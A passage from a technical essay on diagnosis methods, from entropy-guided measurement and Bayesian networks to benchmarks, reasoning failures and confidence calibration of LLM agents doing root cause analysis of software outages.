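GDE measures the remaining uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each diagnosis. With base-2 logarithms, two equally likely diagnoses have an entropy of 1 bit. The four diagnoses above have an entropy of 1.08 bits.

The program doesn't know in advance what a measurement will show, so it averages over the possible results. The expected entropy after measuring a quantity x is

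Hₑ(x) = Σ P(x = v) × H(diagnoses, given x = v)

where the sum runs over the values v that x might have. The best measurement has the lowest expected entropy. If every diagnosis predicts exactly one value for x, the expected reduction equals the entropy of the predicted readings themselves, which is quick to calculate.

| Measurement | Predicted reading | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| M1's output | 4 under {M1}, 6 under the other three | 1.00 bits |
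| M2's output | 6 under {M1} and {A1}, 4 under the double faults | 0.08 bits |
| M3's output | 8 under {M2, M3}, 6 under the other three | 0.05 bits |

For M1's output, the two readings have probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, so the measurement is almost a fair coin toss and yields about 1 bit. For M2's output they have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, which gives

−(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01) ≈ 0.08 bits

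A reading of 4 at M2 would rule out both leading diagnoses, but it would occur only one time in a hundred. The usual reading of 6 would leave M1 and A1 tied.

Engineers often follow the same rule by instinct. If a signal passes through a row of equally reliable inverters and comes out wrong, the best place to measure is the middle, since that splits the possible faulty inverters in half. If the first inverter fails more often than the others, the best place to measure is closer to it.

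GDE looks only one measurement ahead, because comparing whole sequences of measurements would take too much computation. It also assumes that all measurements take the same effort, which is rarely true outside a circuit board. Reading a metric that the shop already records takes almost no effort, whereas adding new logging to a failing service may mean releasing new code during an outage.

After each measurement the program updates the probabilities and chooses the next measurement, a form of sequential diagnosis. De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping when one diagnosis reaches a threshold such as 0.9, or higher if a mistake would have serious consequences. In their worked example the broken components are M2 and A2, whose errors cancel at A2's output. M1's output reads 6, the correct value, and the probability of {A1} rises to 0.942. A program with a threshold of 0.9 would stop there and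 wrongly diagnose A1 as faulty. In the example the program continues, finds 4 at M2's output and 6 at M3's, and ends with {M2, A2} at 0.970, up from less than 0.01 two measurements earlier.

The figure of 0.942 was correct given the model and the readings available at the time. If the failure rates are right, about 6 percent of circuits with those readings will have some other combination of faults, and this circuit was one of them.

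A language model can also choose questions without calculating entropy. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses equipment by interviewing its user. One part of the agent reasons from the conversation alone, while another keeps a weighted list of possible causes. When they disagree, the agent looks for a question whose answer would distinguish between their explanations. For a pump that sometimes fails to start, it might ask whether the motor hums. A hum makes it less likely that the pressure switch is failing to pass power, but it doesn't prove that the starting capacitor is bad, because the motor could be jammed.

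The agent multiplies each cause's weight by a factor for how well the answer fits that cause, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, but the factors are a language model's estimates, which the software softens so that no single answer changes the weights too much. Marozzo and Liò say the weights are not calibrated probabilities. They cite two other systems, BED-LLM and MedClarify, that do select questions by expected information gain, which requires estimating how likely each answer would be under each cause.

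### Bayesian networks and noisy-OR

In the circuit, a diagnosis either predicts a reading or it doesn't, but many symptoms are less certain. A slow database, for example, may cause timeouts on most days but not all. A Bayesian network represents this uncertainty with a graph whose arrows usually run from causes to effects. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the probability of any complete set of values for the variables. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each fault given the observed symptoms.

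The tables can become very large. A symptom with ten possible causes needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows, and nobody has enough incidents to fill them in. The noisy-OR formula replaces the table with one number per cause, qᵢ, the probability that cause i produces the symptom on its own:

P(symptom | causes present) = 1 − (1 − q₀) × Π (1 − qᵢ)

The product includes only the causes that are present, and q₀ accounts for causes outside the list. Suppose a locked table makes the orders service return errors with probability 0.8, a bad release does so with probability 0.5, and q₀ is zero. If both are present, the probability of errors is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

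The formula assumes that each cause acts separately. This fits a patient with two diseases that can both cause fever. It doesn't fit Cloudflare's outage, where neither the permissions change nor the unfiltered query was enough alone. Each would have a q of zero, so noisy-OR would also give their combination a probability of zero. A modeller would need a full probability table for that symptom.

QMR-DT, which Shwe and colleagues published in 1991, is a classical medical network of this kind. Noisy-OR formulas connect its layer of diseases to a layer of findings, such as symptoms and test results. Henry, Pradhan and Choukir (2026) studied what happens to such a model when many findings go unreported, in *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph*.

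Suppose a disease causes fever 90 percent of the time, and nobody has taken the patient's temperature. A program that treats "no fever reported" as "no fever" multiplies the likelihood of the disease by 0.1. If the disease did cause a fever, the correct factor was 0.9, so the program's likelihood for the true disease is a ninth of what it should be. These errors multiply across unchecked findings, and they are largest for diseases with many typical symptoms.

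Henry and colleagues tested this on 4,920 cases covering 41 diseases and 131 symptoms. The noisy-OR model always ranked the right disease first when every symptom was reported. When only 20 percent were reported, its accuracy was 35.9 percent if it counted unreported symptoms as absent, 62.8 percent if it left them out of the calculation, and 72.8 percent if it modelled the reporting process. Counting how many of the reported symptoms each disease can cause, which requires no probabilities, gave 65.3 percent. The cases come from templates rather than patient records, and Henry and colleagues estimated the probabilities from the same cases they tested on, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the absolute scores.

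A probabilistic model can therefore read silence as health, just as agents do, and will attach a precise number to the wrong answer.

### What the probabilities depend on

GDE assigns double faults such low probabilities because it assumes that components fail independently. Suppose M2 and A2 are on the same chip, and in one circuit in a thousand, damage to that chip breaks both. The probability of {M2, A2} then rises from 0.5 percent to about 5 percent, even though the readings and wiring diagram are the same. De Kleer and Williams note that their method could handle dependent faults but would need "voluminous data" to do so. Software services often share a machine, a library or a configuration file, so they can also fail together.

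De Kleer and Williams suggest getting failure rates from the manufacturer or from past observation, which is reasonable for multipliers made in large numbers. A service that changes every week has no comparable record, because last month's failures happened to different code. The rates also affect which measurement to choose. If every component failed with probability 0.1 instead of 0.01, each double fault would have a probability of 5 percent, and reading M2's output would yield 0.47 bits instead of 0.08.

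Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the causes on the list. The circuit model doesn't include wiring faults, so a faulty connection between M1 and A1 gets zero probability, and M1 and A1 share the probability it should have had. If that connection were as likely to fail as a component and could produce the same readings, the three single faults would get about 33 percent each.

A modeller can add an entry for unknown faults, as in Sherlock. The agent in *LLM-as-an-Investigator* keeps an "other cause" on its list, though it can't give that as its final diagnosis. But the entry needs a prior probability and a likelihood for each symptom. The posterior of every named cause depends on how often an unknown fault would produce a particular log message, which is hard to estimate.

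### Probabilistic diagnosis without fault models

A Bayesian network for diagnosis normally needs fault models, because it has to specify how probable each reading is when a component is broken. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, tried to avoid the need for fault models in networks of rain gauges. Dust and debris can block a gauge, which then reports zero rain. Zero is also the most common correct reading, so a blocked gauge's own record may look normal for weeks.

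Tematelewo's methods learn from healthy data how rainfall at one station relates to rainfall at others. If a reading is very improbable given the neighbours' readings, at least one of the gauges involved must be faulty, so those gauges form a statistical version of a conflict. One method lists the combinations of gauges that, if assumed broken, would remove each inconsistency, then uses a solver to find the smallest set that removes all of them. Two others give each gauge a trust score between 0 and 1. They repeatedly lower the scores of gauges with improbable readings and give those gauges less influence on predictions for their neighbours.

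Tematelewo simulated blockages in data from 81 stations in Oklahoma and 23 in Kenya, and measured how many days each method took to raise an alarm while missing no more than 5 percent of the faults. In Oklahoma, with randomly placed faults and up to 10 percent false alarms allowed, the fastest was an existing method that compares each gauge with a few close neighbours. It took 23 days, and the better of the two trust-score methods took 36. When eight neighbouring gauges inside the network failed together, the existing method couldn't meet the targets even with 20 percent false alarms allowed, because a blocked gauge's closest neighbours were blocked too. The trust-score methods took 35 and 42 days. The solver method missed the targets in nearly every setting, which Tematelewo attributes to its rigid yes-or-no flags.

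The trust scores rank suspects but aren't posterior probabilities, and Tematelewo chose the alarm threshold by experiment. The solver method also reintroduces a small fault model, in which blocked gauges report no rain. In a worked example with five gauges, it finds two equally small diagnoses and uses this model to choose between them by how much rain the suspects reported.

*Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) applies a similar idea to machinery. The method rejects a type of fault only when there is enough evidence against it, so several types can remain. For several faults, it improved detection over a traditional approach with fixed alarm thresholds because it raised fewer false alarms. An engineer who needs one answer would still have to choose among the remaining faults, since the method doesn't pick one without evidence.

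### Learning to approximate the posterior

Engineers often don't know how a system's variables affect one another. One could average the posterior probability of each root cause over every possible causal graph, giving more weight to graphs that fit the data, but there are far too many graphs to do this directly. *PRIM* (Lohse, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to approximate this average.

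PRIM is a neural network that was trained to identify the broken variables in artificial systems with random causal graphs. Each system had one or more broken variables. Some faults shifted a variable's average or made it noisier, others changed how strongly it responded to its causes, and others fixed it at one value. PRIM takes data from before and during a failure, and a list of the variables that triggered alarms. It scores every variable in a single pass, which takes about 7 milliseconds for systems of up to 100 variables.

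On artificial systems like those it was trained on, PRIM identified the root cause more often than every method it was compared with, including some that had the true causal graph. On PetShop, a cloud application with deliberately injected faults, PRIM's top three suggestions included the true cause 79 percent of the time, only slightly more than the 78 percent for a simple method based on correlation. On data from a partly simulated factory, PRIM scored 0.27 out of 1 for the full system, the best result among methods that don't need a causal graph. On smaller parts of the factory it scored 0.61, behind 0.75 for BARO, which ranks variables by how far they deviate from normal.

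These scores measure rankings, so a program could do well on them with badly wrong probabilities. PRIM's output approximates the posterior for the kinds of system its designers chose to generate. Lohse and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy can suffer when real failures differ from the generated ones, and they see this in the full factory data. In the training examples, for instance, the root cause is never the variable that triggered the alarm, although in practice the broken component sometimes triggers it. PRIM also assumes that no unmeasured variable affects several measured ones, and it can't use a system model even when engineers have a good one.

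### Searching a causal graph

*Root Cause Analysis of Failures from Partial Causal Structures* (Ikram, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts with a known causal graph and examines how few statistical tests are needed to find a single root cause. Each test compares one variable before and during the failure. If the variable has changed, the root cause must be that variable or something upstream of it. If it hasn't changed, the test rules out that variable and everything upstream of it.

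In the shop, two tests rule out everything except the orders service O. The catalogue service C hasn't changed, which rules out C and the database D upstream of it. O has changed, which rules out the front end F downstream of it.

Ikram and colleagues show that this is equivalent to interactive graph search, a known problem in which a player finds a hidden point in a graph by asking yes-or-no questions about which points can reach it. In the worst case, the number of tests grows in proportion to log₂ n + d log₁₊d n, where n is the number of variables and d is the largest number of direct causes any variable has. For a chain of 100 variables, testing the middle of the remaining variables each time finds the root cause in about seven tests.

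The search assumes that every test result is correct. In simulations with limited data, its accuracy fell sharply as the graphs grew, since one wrong result can eliminate the true cause and send all later tests to the wrong part of the graph. The search also assumes that a fault always changes everything downstream, so it can wrongly rule out D if C is answering from a cache.

Ikram and colleagues therefore recommend a slower method, RCG, for practical use. It learns as much of the causal graph as it can from normal operation. After a failure, it ranks each variable by how much its behaviour changed beyond what changes in its possible direct causes would explain. In simulated systems with 100 variables, RCG ranked the true cause first 78 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for an older method that doesn't learn a graph beforehand. On four real outages at one company, the simplest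 version of RCG ranked the true cause first twice, fifth once and seventh once. Versions that used more elaborate tests to learn the graph did no better on any outage and missed the cause of one entirely.

These tests are all calculations on telemetry that the system has already recorded, so they cannot provide new measurements. GDE's rule can recommend a new measurement, which can help when the existing data leave two causes tied.

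### Interventions as tests

Changing the system can also separate causes that fit all the existing data. Lohse and colleagues distinguish a hard intervention, which fixes a variable at a chosen value, from a soft intervention, which changes how a variable responds to its causes. Like Ikram and colleagues, they treat the failure itself as a soft intervention with an unknown target, whereas engineers who intervene know what they meant to change.

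The entropy rule also works for interventions. Replacing M1 would correct A1's output only if {M1} is the correct diagnosis, so it yields about 1 bit of information, the same as measuring M1's output. Replacing M1 would also fix the circuit nearly half the time, but it uses up a part and requires someone to open the case.

The common interventions for software are rollback, repair, replay and fault injection. A rollback returns a service to an earlier version. Replay sends recorded requests to a copy of the system to see whether the failure happens again. In fault injection, engineers deliberately break something, usually in a copy, and compare the symptoms with those of the real failure.

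An intervention may restore service without providing any evidence about the cause. Suppose an orders service is failing because of either a bad release (75 percent probability) or stuck connections that any restart would clear (25 percent). A rollback, which includes a restart, stops the errors in either case. Restarting the current release would distinguish the two causes and yield 0.81 bits of information, but customers would have a 75 percent chance of still seeing errors, so the operator should roll back. Whoever writes the incident report may then say that the rollback confirmed a bad release, although it added no evidence for one.

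Systems also recover by themselves. Suppose a proposed cause has a probability of 50 percent, fixing it would certainly stop the errors if it is the real cause, and similar outages end within ten minutes without help 30 percent of the time. If the errors stop within ten minutes of the fix, the probability rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.15), or about 77 percent. Undoing the fix to see whether the errors return would give much stronger evidence, but few operators would risk bringing the errors back for paying customers.

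A repair can also hide a fault without removing it. If a service crashes because it never releases memory it has finished with, giving it more memory will stop the crashes for a while. An engineer who had blamed heavy traffic would see this as confirmation.

Replay avoids some of these problems because engineers can restart the copy, restore the suspect release and repeat the test as often as they like. If the failure recurs with the suspect release but not with the old one, that is good evidence that the suspect release is at fault. If the failure doesn't recur, the release may still be at fault, because the copy may have less data, less traffic or different timing.

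Fault injection tests whether a cause could produce the symptoms. Locking the orders table in a copy of the shop would show whether the orders service fails while the catalogue service keeps working, but not whether anyone locked the table on the day of the outage. Repeating the injections and counting how often each fault produces each symptom can also supply the probabilities for a noisy-OR model.

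Researchers test diagnosis programs on injected faults because they know the true cause of each one, but such tests can be too easy. Henry and colleagues tried a ranking method on 451 injected failures in Train Ticket, a demonstration ticket-booking application, and it ranked the true cause first 89.1 percent of the time without using the alarms. The graph supplied with each failure had been built around the injected fault, so a service's position in the graph was enough to identify the cause. When they made the method start from the alarms, its accuracy fell to 53.0 percent.

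Operators have good reasons to avoid experiments on a live system. During an outage their first job is to restore service, and a wrong guess can prolong the failure or spread it to other customers. Some changes, such as deleting data or altering its format, are hard to reverse. With industrial equipment, a bad experiment can injure someone. GDE assumes that measuring a device doesn't affect it, and an intervention breaks that assumption because later readings come from a system the operator has changed. A restart also erases the service's memory, which may have held the only record of the original fault.

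## How often agents find the cause, and whether they can show why

Researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are collections of failures with known causes. The agent gets a description of the problem and access to the telemetry, and a program compares its answer with the recorded cause. Many benchmarks score only the final answer, so an agent that misreads most of the telemetry but still names the right component gets the same score as one that worked out the cause.

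### Scores on OpenRCA

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 335 failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online market, along with 68 GB of telemetry. Each question covers a half-hour window and asks for the faulty component, the reason, the start time or a combination of these. The agent scores a point only if every requested item is right. The prompt lists all the possible components and reasons, so a program can match answers exactly.

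The lists also make some questions easy to guess. The telecom system has only five possible reasons, so an agent asked only for the reason has a one in five chance of guessing correctly.

In 2025 the best result was 11.3 percent, from Claude 3.5 running in RCA-agent, the planner-and-executor design that Xu and colleagues built for the benchmark. Kim, Park and colleagues ran the same agent with five other models and got between 3.9 and 12.5 percent (*Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*). Gopal and Krishnan ran it with GPT-5.2 (*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, 2026), and their scores for the separate systems add up to 74 of the 335 failures, or 22 percent.

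LLM Stats, a website that tracks benchmark results, listed a higher score of 34.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 in June 2026. Gopal and Krishnan also quote published results of about 39 percent overall for RCAFlow, a system that follows troubleshooting documents. Without its file of written rules about faults, RCAFlow drops to about 12 percent. Newer models have come out since these runs, so today's agents may well do better.

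An overall score can be a poor guide for any one system. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, note that engineers often treat the overall winner as a recommendation for their own system, and they audited that habit across 11 systems. In Kim and colleagues' results, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score, but GPT-5 mini did better on the telecom system, although the difference was only two failures out of 51.

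OpenRCA is also simpler than real diagnostic work. Three engineers removed failures whose cause they couldn't find in the telemetry, and the agent is told which half hour to examine and how many faults to look for. In *ORCA-Bench*, Gong, Choi and colleagues tested five frontier models on a running shop application with 19 services. There, the agent may start from a report as vague as "users are reporting site issues". The best model found every root cause in 25.3 percent of incidents at medium difficulty and about 10 percent at the hardest setting.

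### Were the older benchmarks too easy?

Some earlier benchmarks probably made diagnosis look easier than it is. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) finds popular public benchmarks too simple in the faults they inject, the way their services call one another and the patterns in their telemetry. It introduces a replacement benchmark, which later work calls RCABench, with 1,430 validated failures from 9,152 injected faults.

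The test set-up can also give away much of the answer. On part of OpenRCA, Gopal and Krishnan tried a crude method that picks the components with the most extreme readings. The true cause was among its top three suggestions 64.3 percent of the time when it was told which group of metrics to use. The right group depends on whether the fault was in a machine, a service or a single copy of a service. Without that hint, the figure was 14.3 percent, which is close to chance. With it, the crude method beat four algorithms that try to infer cause and effect from the data.

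Agents may soon do well even on harder benchmarks. On a sample of 500 failures from RCABench, the best agent that Lu and colleagues tested named a faulty service 90 percent of the time. Naming a service is much easier than answering most of OpenRCA's questions, because the agent doesn't have to give the reason for the failure or its start time.

### Lucky guesses and ungrounded diagnoses

*DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for failures in data pipelines, calls a correct label with unsupported reasoning a "lucky guess". To detect one, a benchmark needs a record of what good reasoning would have included. *DataTrace* derives this from the pipeline's lineage, which shows where each piece of data came from.

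*A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* takes a simpler approach in its larger dataset, AIOps2025, which contains 400 injected faults. The location and type of fault each count for 40 percent of the score, and evidence and brevity for 10 percent each. The evidence score is the share of expected items that the agent mentions. For an overloaded email service, the expected items include the metric name "pod_cpu_usage", and a program searches for it in the first 20 characters of each observation the agent reports. This check shows whether the agent looked in the right place but not whether it understood what it found. An agent that identified every location and type correctly but gave no relevant evidence could still score up to 90 out of 100.

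*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) labels the propagation path as well as the root cause. Its labelling method, PAVE, starts from faults that researchers injected, so they know the cause and can verify each step forwards from it to the observed symptom. Working backwards from the symptom is harder. In the shop from earlier sections, errors in the front end could have started in any of the four services, but a fault injected into the orders service can reach the front end by only a few routes.

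A related dataset, *OpenRCA-2.0-Lite v1* (2026), has the data needed for this kind of labelling: telemetry from before and after each fault injection, details of the fault, and a verified causal chain. In one case, researchers overloaded the processor of a hotel-booking application's search service, and alarms appeared in the search service and the front end.

Fang and colleagues tested 11 frontier models on 500 cases. The averages depend heavily on what counts as success:

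| What the agent had to get right | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The exact set of root causes | 20.7% |
| At least one correct root-cause service | 76.0% |
| At least one correct service, with a verified path to the symptom | 61.5% |

A diagnosis is ungrounded if it names a correct service but doesn't connect it to the symptom by a verified path. Agents named a correct service in 76.0 percent of their answers and also gave a verified path in 61.5 percent, so about one in five of the answers with a correct service were ungrounded.

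The gap between 76.0 and 20.7 percent is larger. Naming one correct service is a lenient standard, because an agent that blamed all four services in the shop would always meet it. The 76.0 percent figure might satisfy an engineer who wants a place to start looking, but the 20.7 percent figure should matter more to someone who lets the agent restart services by itself.

An agent that gives an ungrounded diagnosis may have found the right service from good evidence rather than by guessing, and then drawn the path incorrectly. An agent that knows how web shops are usually built could also write down the correct path without checking any of it. Telling these cases apart requires looking at what the agent did.

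### Following the agent's steps

Lu and colleagues labelled the propagation path for each of their 500 failures and compared it with the services and links that nine agent designs reported over 5,000 runs. Their measure, F1, is 1 if the two match exactly and falls with each missing or extra service or link.

Even when agents named the right root cause, their average F1 for links was never above 0.67. For services it reached 0.83, so the agents were better at identifying which services were affected than at tracing how the fault spread. Switching one agent from Qwen 3.5 Plus to Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its root-cause accuracy from 79.2 to 90.0 percent, but its F1 for links on correct answers only rose from 0.66 to 0.67.

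With Qwen as its model, an agent based on Claude Code was right 89.5 percent of the time when the root cause was two steps from the symptom, but only 57.1 percent when it was five steps away. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy did not decline steadily with distance.

Among the agents that investigate step by step, wrong runs took more rounds than correct ones, by up to 11 rounds on average. In correct runs, agents tended to stay on the affected services and follow up on what they had just found, while in wrong runs they moved to unrelated services or ignored a useful result.

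### Sixteen ways to reason badly

Riddell and colleagues at the University of Waterloo tried to test reasoning separately from searching through telemetry. They gave the models ready-made alerts and a graph of the system that the models could read or explore with simple tools. They ran 48,000 simulated failure scenarios, based on 300 faults in two demonstration applications.

The study tested six open-weight models, which companies can run on their own machines: Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 4 and 32 billion, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, Command R+ with 104 billion, and a 70-billion version of DeepSeek-R1. The best model gave the right location and fault type in one of its three hypotheses 36 percent of the time on the smaller application and 9 percent on the larger one, compared with 6 percent and 0.4 percent for random guessing. None of the six models is close to the current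 frontier, so the list of mistakes is likely to stay useful for longer than these accuracy figures.

The 16 types of reasoning failure fall into three groups:

| Group | Failures |
|---|---|
| General | Inventing evidence; putting events in the wrong order; claiming unsupported causal links; relying on weak evidence; fixating on an early hypothesis; using invalid logic; contradicting itself |
| Specific to diagnosis | Misreading metrics; blaming the component that shows the symptom; blaming one copy of a service without evidence that separates it from the others; choosing evidence arbitrarily |
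| Procedural | Keeping a belief after contrary evidence; treating imagined tool results as real; speculating at length; repeating steps without progress; getting arithmetic wrong |

GPT-5 marked these failures in 3,073 of the runs. Four of the failures were most clearly correlated with wrong answers: fixating on an early hypothesis, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily and keeping a belief after contrary evidence. Runs with any one of these were at least 45 percent less likely to be correct than runs without it. These correlations don't establish cause, since a hard case could easily lead to both the repeated steps and the wrong answer.

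Two failures, relying on weak evidence and blaming the component that shows the symptom, were more common in runs that contained a correct answer. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that each model supply three hypotheses, because a model with a good first one often had to pad the list.

Accuracy had little to do with whether the proposed paths existed in the system graph. On the smaller application, Llama 3.3 and the smallest Qwen model, using different workflows, each had a fully correct hypothesis in their top three 29 percent of the time. But Llama 3.3 gave at least one valid path in 78 percent of runs, compared with 2 percent for Qwen. Qwen explored the graph in fewer than a quarter of its runs, so it had to guess most of its paths.

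### Not looking, misreading, and not having the data

An agent can give a wrong answer because it never looked at the decisive evidence, because it misunderstood that evidence, or because the evidence doesn't favour one cause over another. Each problem needs a different remedy, though a single run can have more than one.

Agents often fail to check relevant data. Kim and colleagues found that agents skipped a relevant component or metric in 63.9 percent of 1,675 runs on OpenRCA, even though the prompt listed the candidates. Some agents checked processor metrics and never looked at the network. In about 27 percent of runs, agents relied on a single kind of telemetry. Lu and colleagues describe a disk fault in a storage node that showed up only as slow responses elsewhere. The agent blamed an advertising service whose metrics were always noisy and never examined the storage layer.

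Misreading the data was even more common, occurring in 71.2 percent of Kim and colleagues' runs. The agent retrieved the right numbers but gave a plausible explanation that didn't match them. In 39.9 percent of runs, the agent mistook a symptom for the cause. Lu and colleagues found that in 86 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong runs, the agent misunderstood which service a reading described, so it could confuse the service making a call with the one receiving it.

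Agents' failures to look at data seem easier to fix than their misreadings of it. When Kim and colleagues told an agent to form a hypothesis for every group of metrics, it looked more widely but misread the data about as often. Lu and colleagues built DiagGuard, a tool that shows the agent what data exist before it starts and makes it review its conclusion before it answers. Accuracy rose in all 14 set-ups they tried, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The share of runs in which the agent dropped a source of evidence after an error or an empty result fell from 15.1 to 4.7 percent, but confusion about what a reading describes didn't fall significantly.

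Kim and colleagues blame the shared agent design for the most common mistakes because all five of their models made them at similar rates. But GPT-5.2 later scored 22 percent with the same basic agent, so the model matters too.

Good general advice can also mislead an agent. Gopal and Krishnan built an agent and told it to prefer the component whose trouble started first, since causes come before effects. On one set of 78 failures, 53 percent of the start times it gave fell on the edge of the half-hour window, where no fault in the benchmark could have begun. They suspect that the first readings in a window were often left over from the previous fault. Removing the instruction raised the number of fully correct answers from 11 to 19.

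Cases where the data can't settle the answer are harder to identify. Gopal and Krishnan gave a model the correct answer to each question and had it look for a chain of evidence leading there. If it found one, they attributed the error to the agent's reasoning, and if not, they called the data ambiguous. The reason for a fault was ambiguous more often than its location or start time. In 69 of 70 cases the faulty component had some abnormal metrics, so the evidence was rarely missing altogether. But other components may have looked just as abnormal, and a model given the answer can find evidence that fits it but wouldn't have singled it out beforehand. Gopal and Krishnan therefore treat their count of ambiguous cases as a minimum.

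The problem is clearer in written incident reports. *CloudIR-Bench* contains 950 of them from five cloud systems. Models get the title, a summary and a description of the impact, and have to write the root cause. In one example, Gmail delivered mail late around the world for about an hour and rejected some incoming messages. The cause was a configuration change that affected how Gmail handles traffic, but nothing in the description distinguishes that from a software bug or a hardware failure. A model could still guess "a configuration change" and be right, only because such changes cause many outages.

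The scores on this benchmark don't help much either, because they make the best and worst models hard to tell apart. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the top answers of all eight models averaged between 77 and 82 out of 100 on every system.

Sometimes the missing evidence exists outside the telemetry. In *ORCA-Bench*, removing the source code lowered every model's accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points, which suggests that the telemetry alone was not enough to identify some causes.

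### What a formal check could catch

The simple tests of evidence, timing and links described earlier would catch several of these mistakes. A program can also reject a cause that isn't on the list of allowed faults, a mistake that appeared in 82 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong runs. But passing such tests is weak evidence that a diagnosis is correct. Llama 3.3 produced many valid paths but few correct answers, and a time check would have accepted the misleading start times in Gopal and Krishnan's experiment because the abnormal readings were real.

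A consistency check against a model of the whole system could also catch many cases where an agent never looked at the faulty component, provided that a separate program supplies all the telemetry. For example, the agent that blamed the advertising service never looked at the storage node. If the system model includes the storage nodes and the response time of a healthy disk, the disk's readings contradict the claim that only the advertising service is broken, and the solver would return a conflict containing the storage node. The same check would reject many diagnoses that mistake a symptom for the cause, just as the shop's model ruled out the front end as the only fault. It would miss a disk fault if nobody had put disks in the model or recorded their response times.

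Whether a check catches an agent's misreading depends on where the check gets its observations. If a program reads the metrics directly, the agent's misreading doesn't affect the check. If the agent writes down the observations for the solver and assigns a reading to the wrong service, the solver uses that error as a fact and may confirm the agent's mistake.

A solver tests only the diagnosis an agent produces, so it can't detect whether the agent fixated on its first idea or kept repeating itself, two of the clearest signs of a wrong answer in the Waterloo study. If the diagnosis contradicts the telemetry, the check fails and the agent has to reconsider. But the check passes if the agent fixated on one of several diagnoses that all fit the telemetry.

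A consistency check can't detect a lucky guess, because if the model is correct, the right component passes however the agent arrived at it. An engineer who only wants to fix the service may not mind, since the check provides some of the support missing from the agent's explanation. But someone deciding whether to trust the agent with the next outage would still need to examine its steps, or at least test each link in its path separately.

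When the data don't determine a single diagnosis, a solver can't either, but it can show that several remain possible. It returned four minimal diagnoses for the multiplier circuit, whereas most of these benchmarks require an agent to give one answer and mark it wrong if it picks a different but equally good one. Given only the summary of the Gmail incident, a solver would rule out almost no part of the mail system until someone supplied more telemetry.

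## Whether an agent's stated confidence can be trusted

An agent can attach a number to its diagnosis, such as "90 percent confident that the orders service is at fault". There is often no calculation behind this number, even though it looks like a posterior probability from a Bayesian network. An engineer can judge whether to believe it by checking how often the agent has been right when it gave that number before.

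### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's stated confidence is calibrated if, at each level of confidence, the share of correct diagnoses matches that level. An agent that states 90 percent confidence in each of 100 diagnoses should get about 90 right. If it gets only 60 right, its confidence is badly calibrated.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. It sorts the diagnoses into bins by confidence, for example 80 to 90 percent, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

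ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Bₘ is a bin, |Bₘ| is the number of diagnoses in it, and n is the total number of diagnoses. All 100 diagnoses fall in one bin, so the ECE is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Each of the 60 right answers contributes 0.1² = 0.01 and each of the 40 wrong ones contributes 0.9² = 0.81, for an average of 0.33. Lower is better for both measures.

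The agent could reduce its ECE to zero by saying "60 percent" every time, but that wouldn't help anyone decide which of the 100 diagnoses to believe. For that, the agent needs discrimination, which means giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

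These four agents each get 60 of 100 diagnoses right:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on everything | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on everything | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 50 diagnoses (45 right), 30% on the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 99% on all the right ones, 95% on all the wrong ones | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The agent in the last row is very poorly calibrated, but it would be the most useful of the four to an engineer who knew its record, because it is always right when it states 99 percent confidence and always wrong when it states 95 percent. Adjusting the stated confidence can't help with the agent that always says 60 percent, because any formula would convert every 60 to the same number, whether the diagnosis was right or wrong.

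### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the agent for one. In *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures*, Henry, Pradhan and Popovic (2026) asked a language model to diagnose Wi-Fi faults from recorded network traffic and state its confidence. The stated confidence was exactly 0.95 in 71 percent of cases, regardless of how hard the case was.

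A language model also assigns a probability to each token (piece of text) it writes, and researchers can average these into a confidence score. According to *DualStake* (2026), they often prefer stated numbers because the token probabilities may be inaccessible and because training a model to follow instructions can make them a poor guide to its real uncertainty. Token probabilities also partly reflect word choice, since a model may put a high probability on one cause but split it between "database" and "data store".

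Confidence can also be estimated from agreement between repeated runs. If seven runs out of ten blame the database, the confidence is 70 percent. But the runs use the same model and can share its mistakes. The Cisco team's system, PROBE, generated nine candidate diagnoses for each recording. Taking a majority vote lowered its evidence score from 0.912 for a single run to 0.842, because cautious answers outvoted correct ones. Half of the confirmed faults came out as "no issue" or "insufficient evidence". A further step that compared all the candidates with the recorded packets, instead of counting votes, raised the score to 0.957.

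A second model can rate the diagnosis. This works even if only the first model's text is available, although the second model may accept the same wrong explanations as the first.

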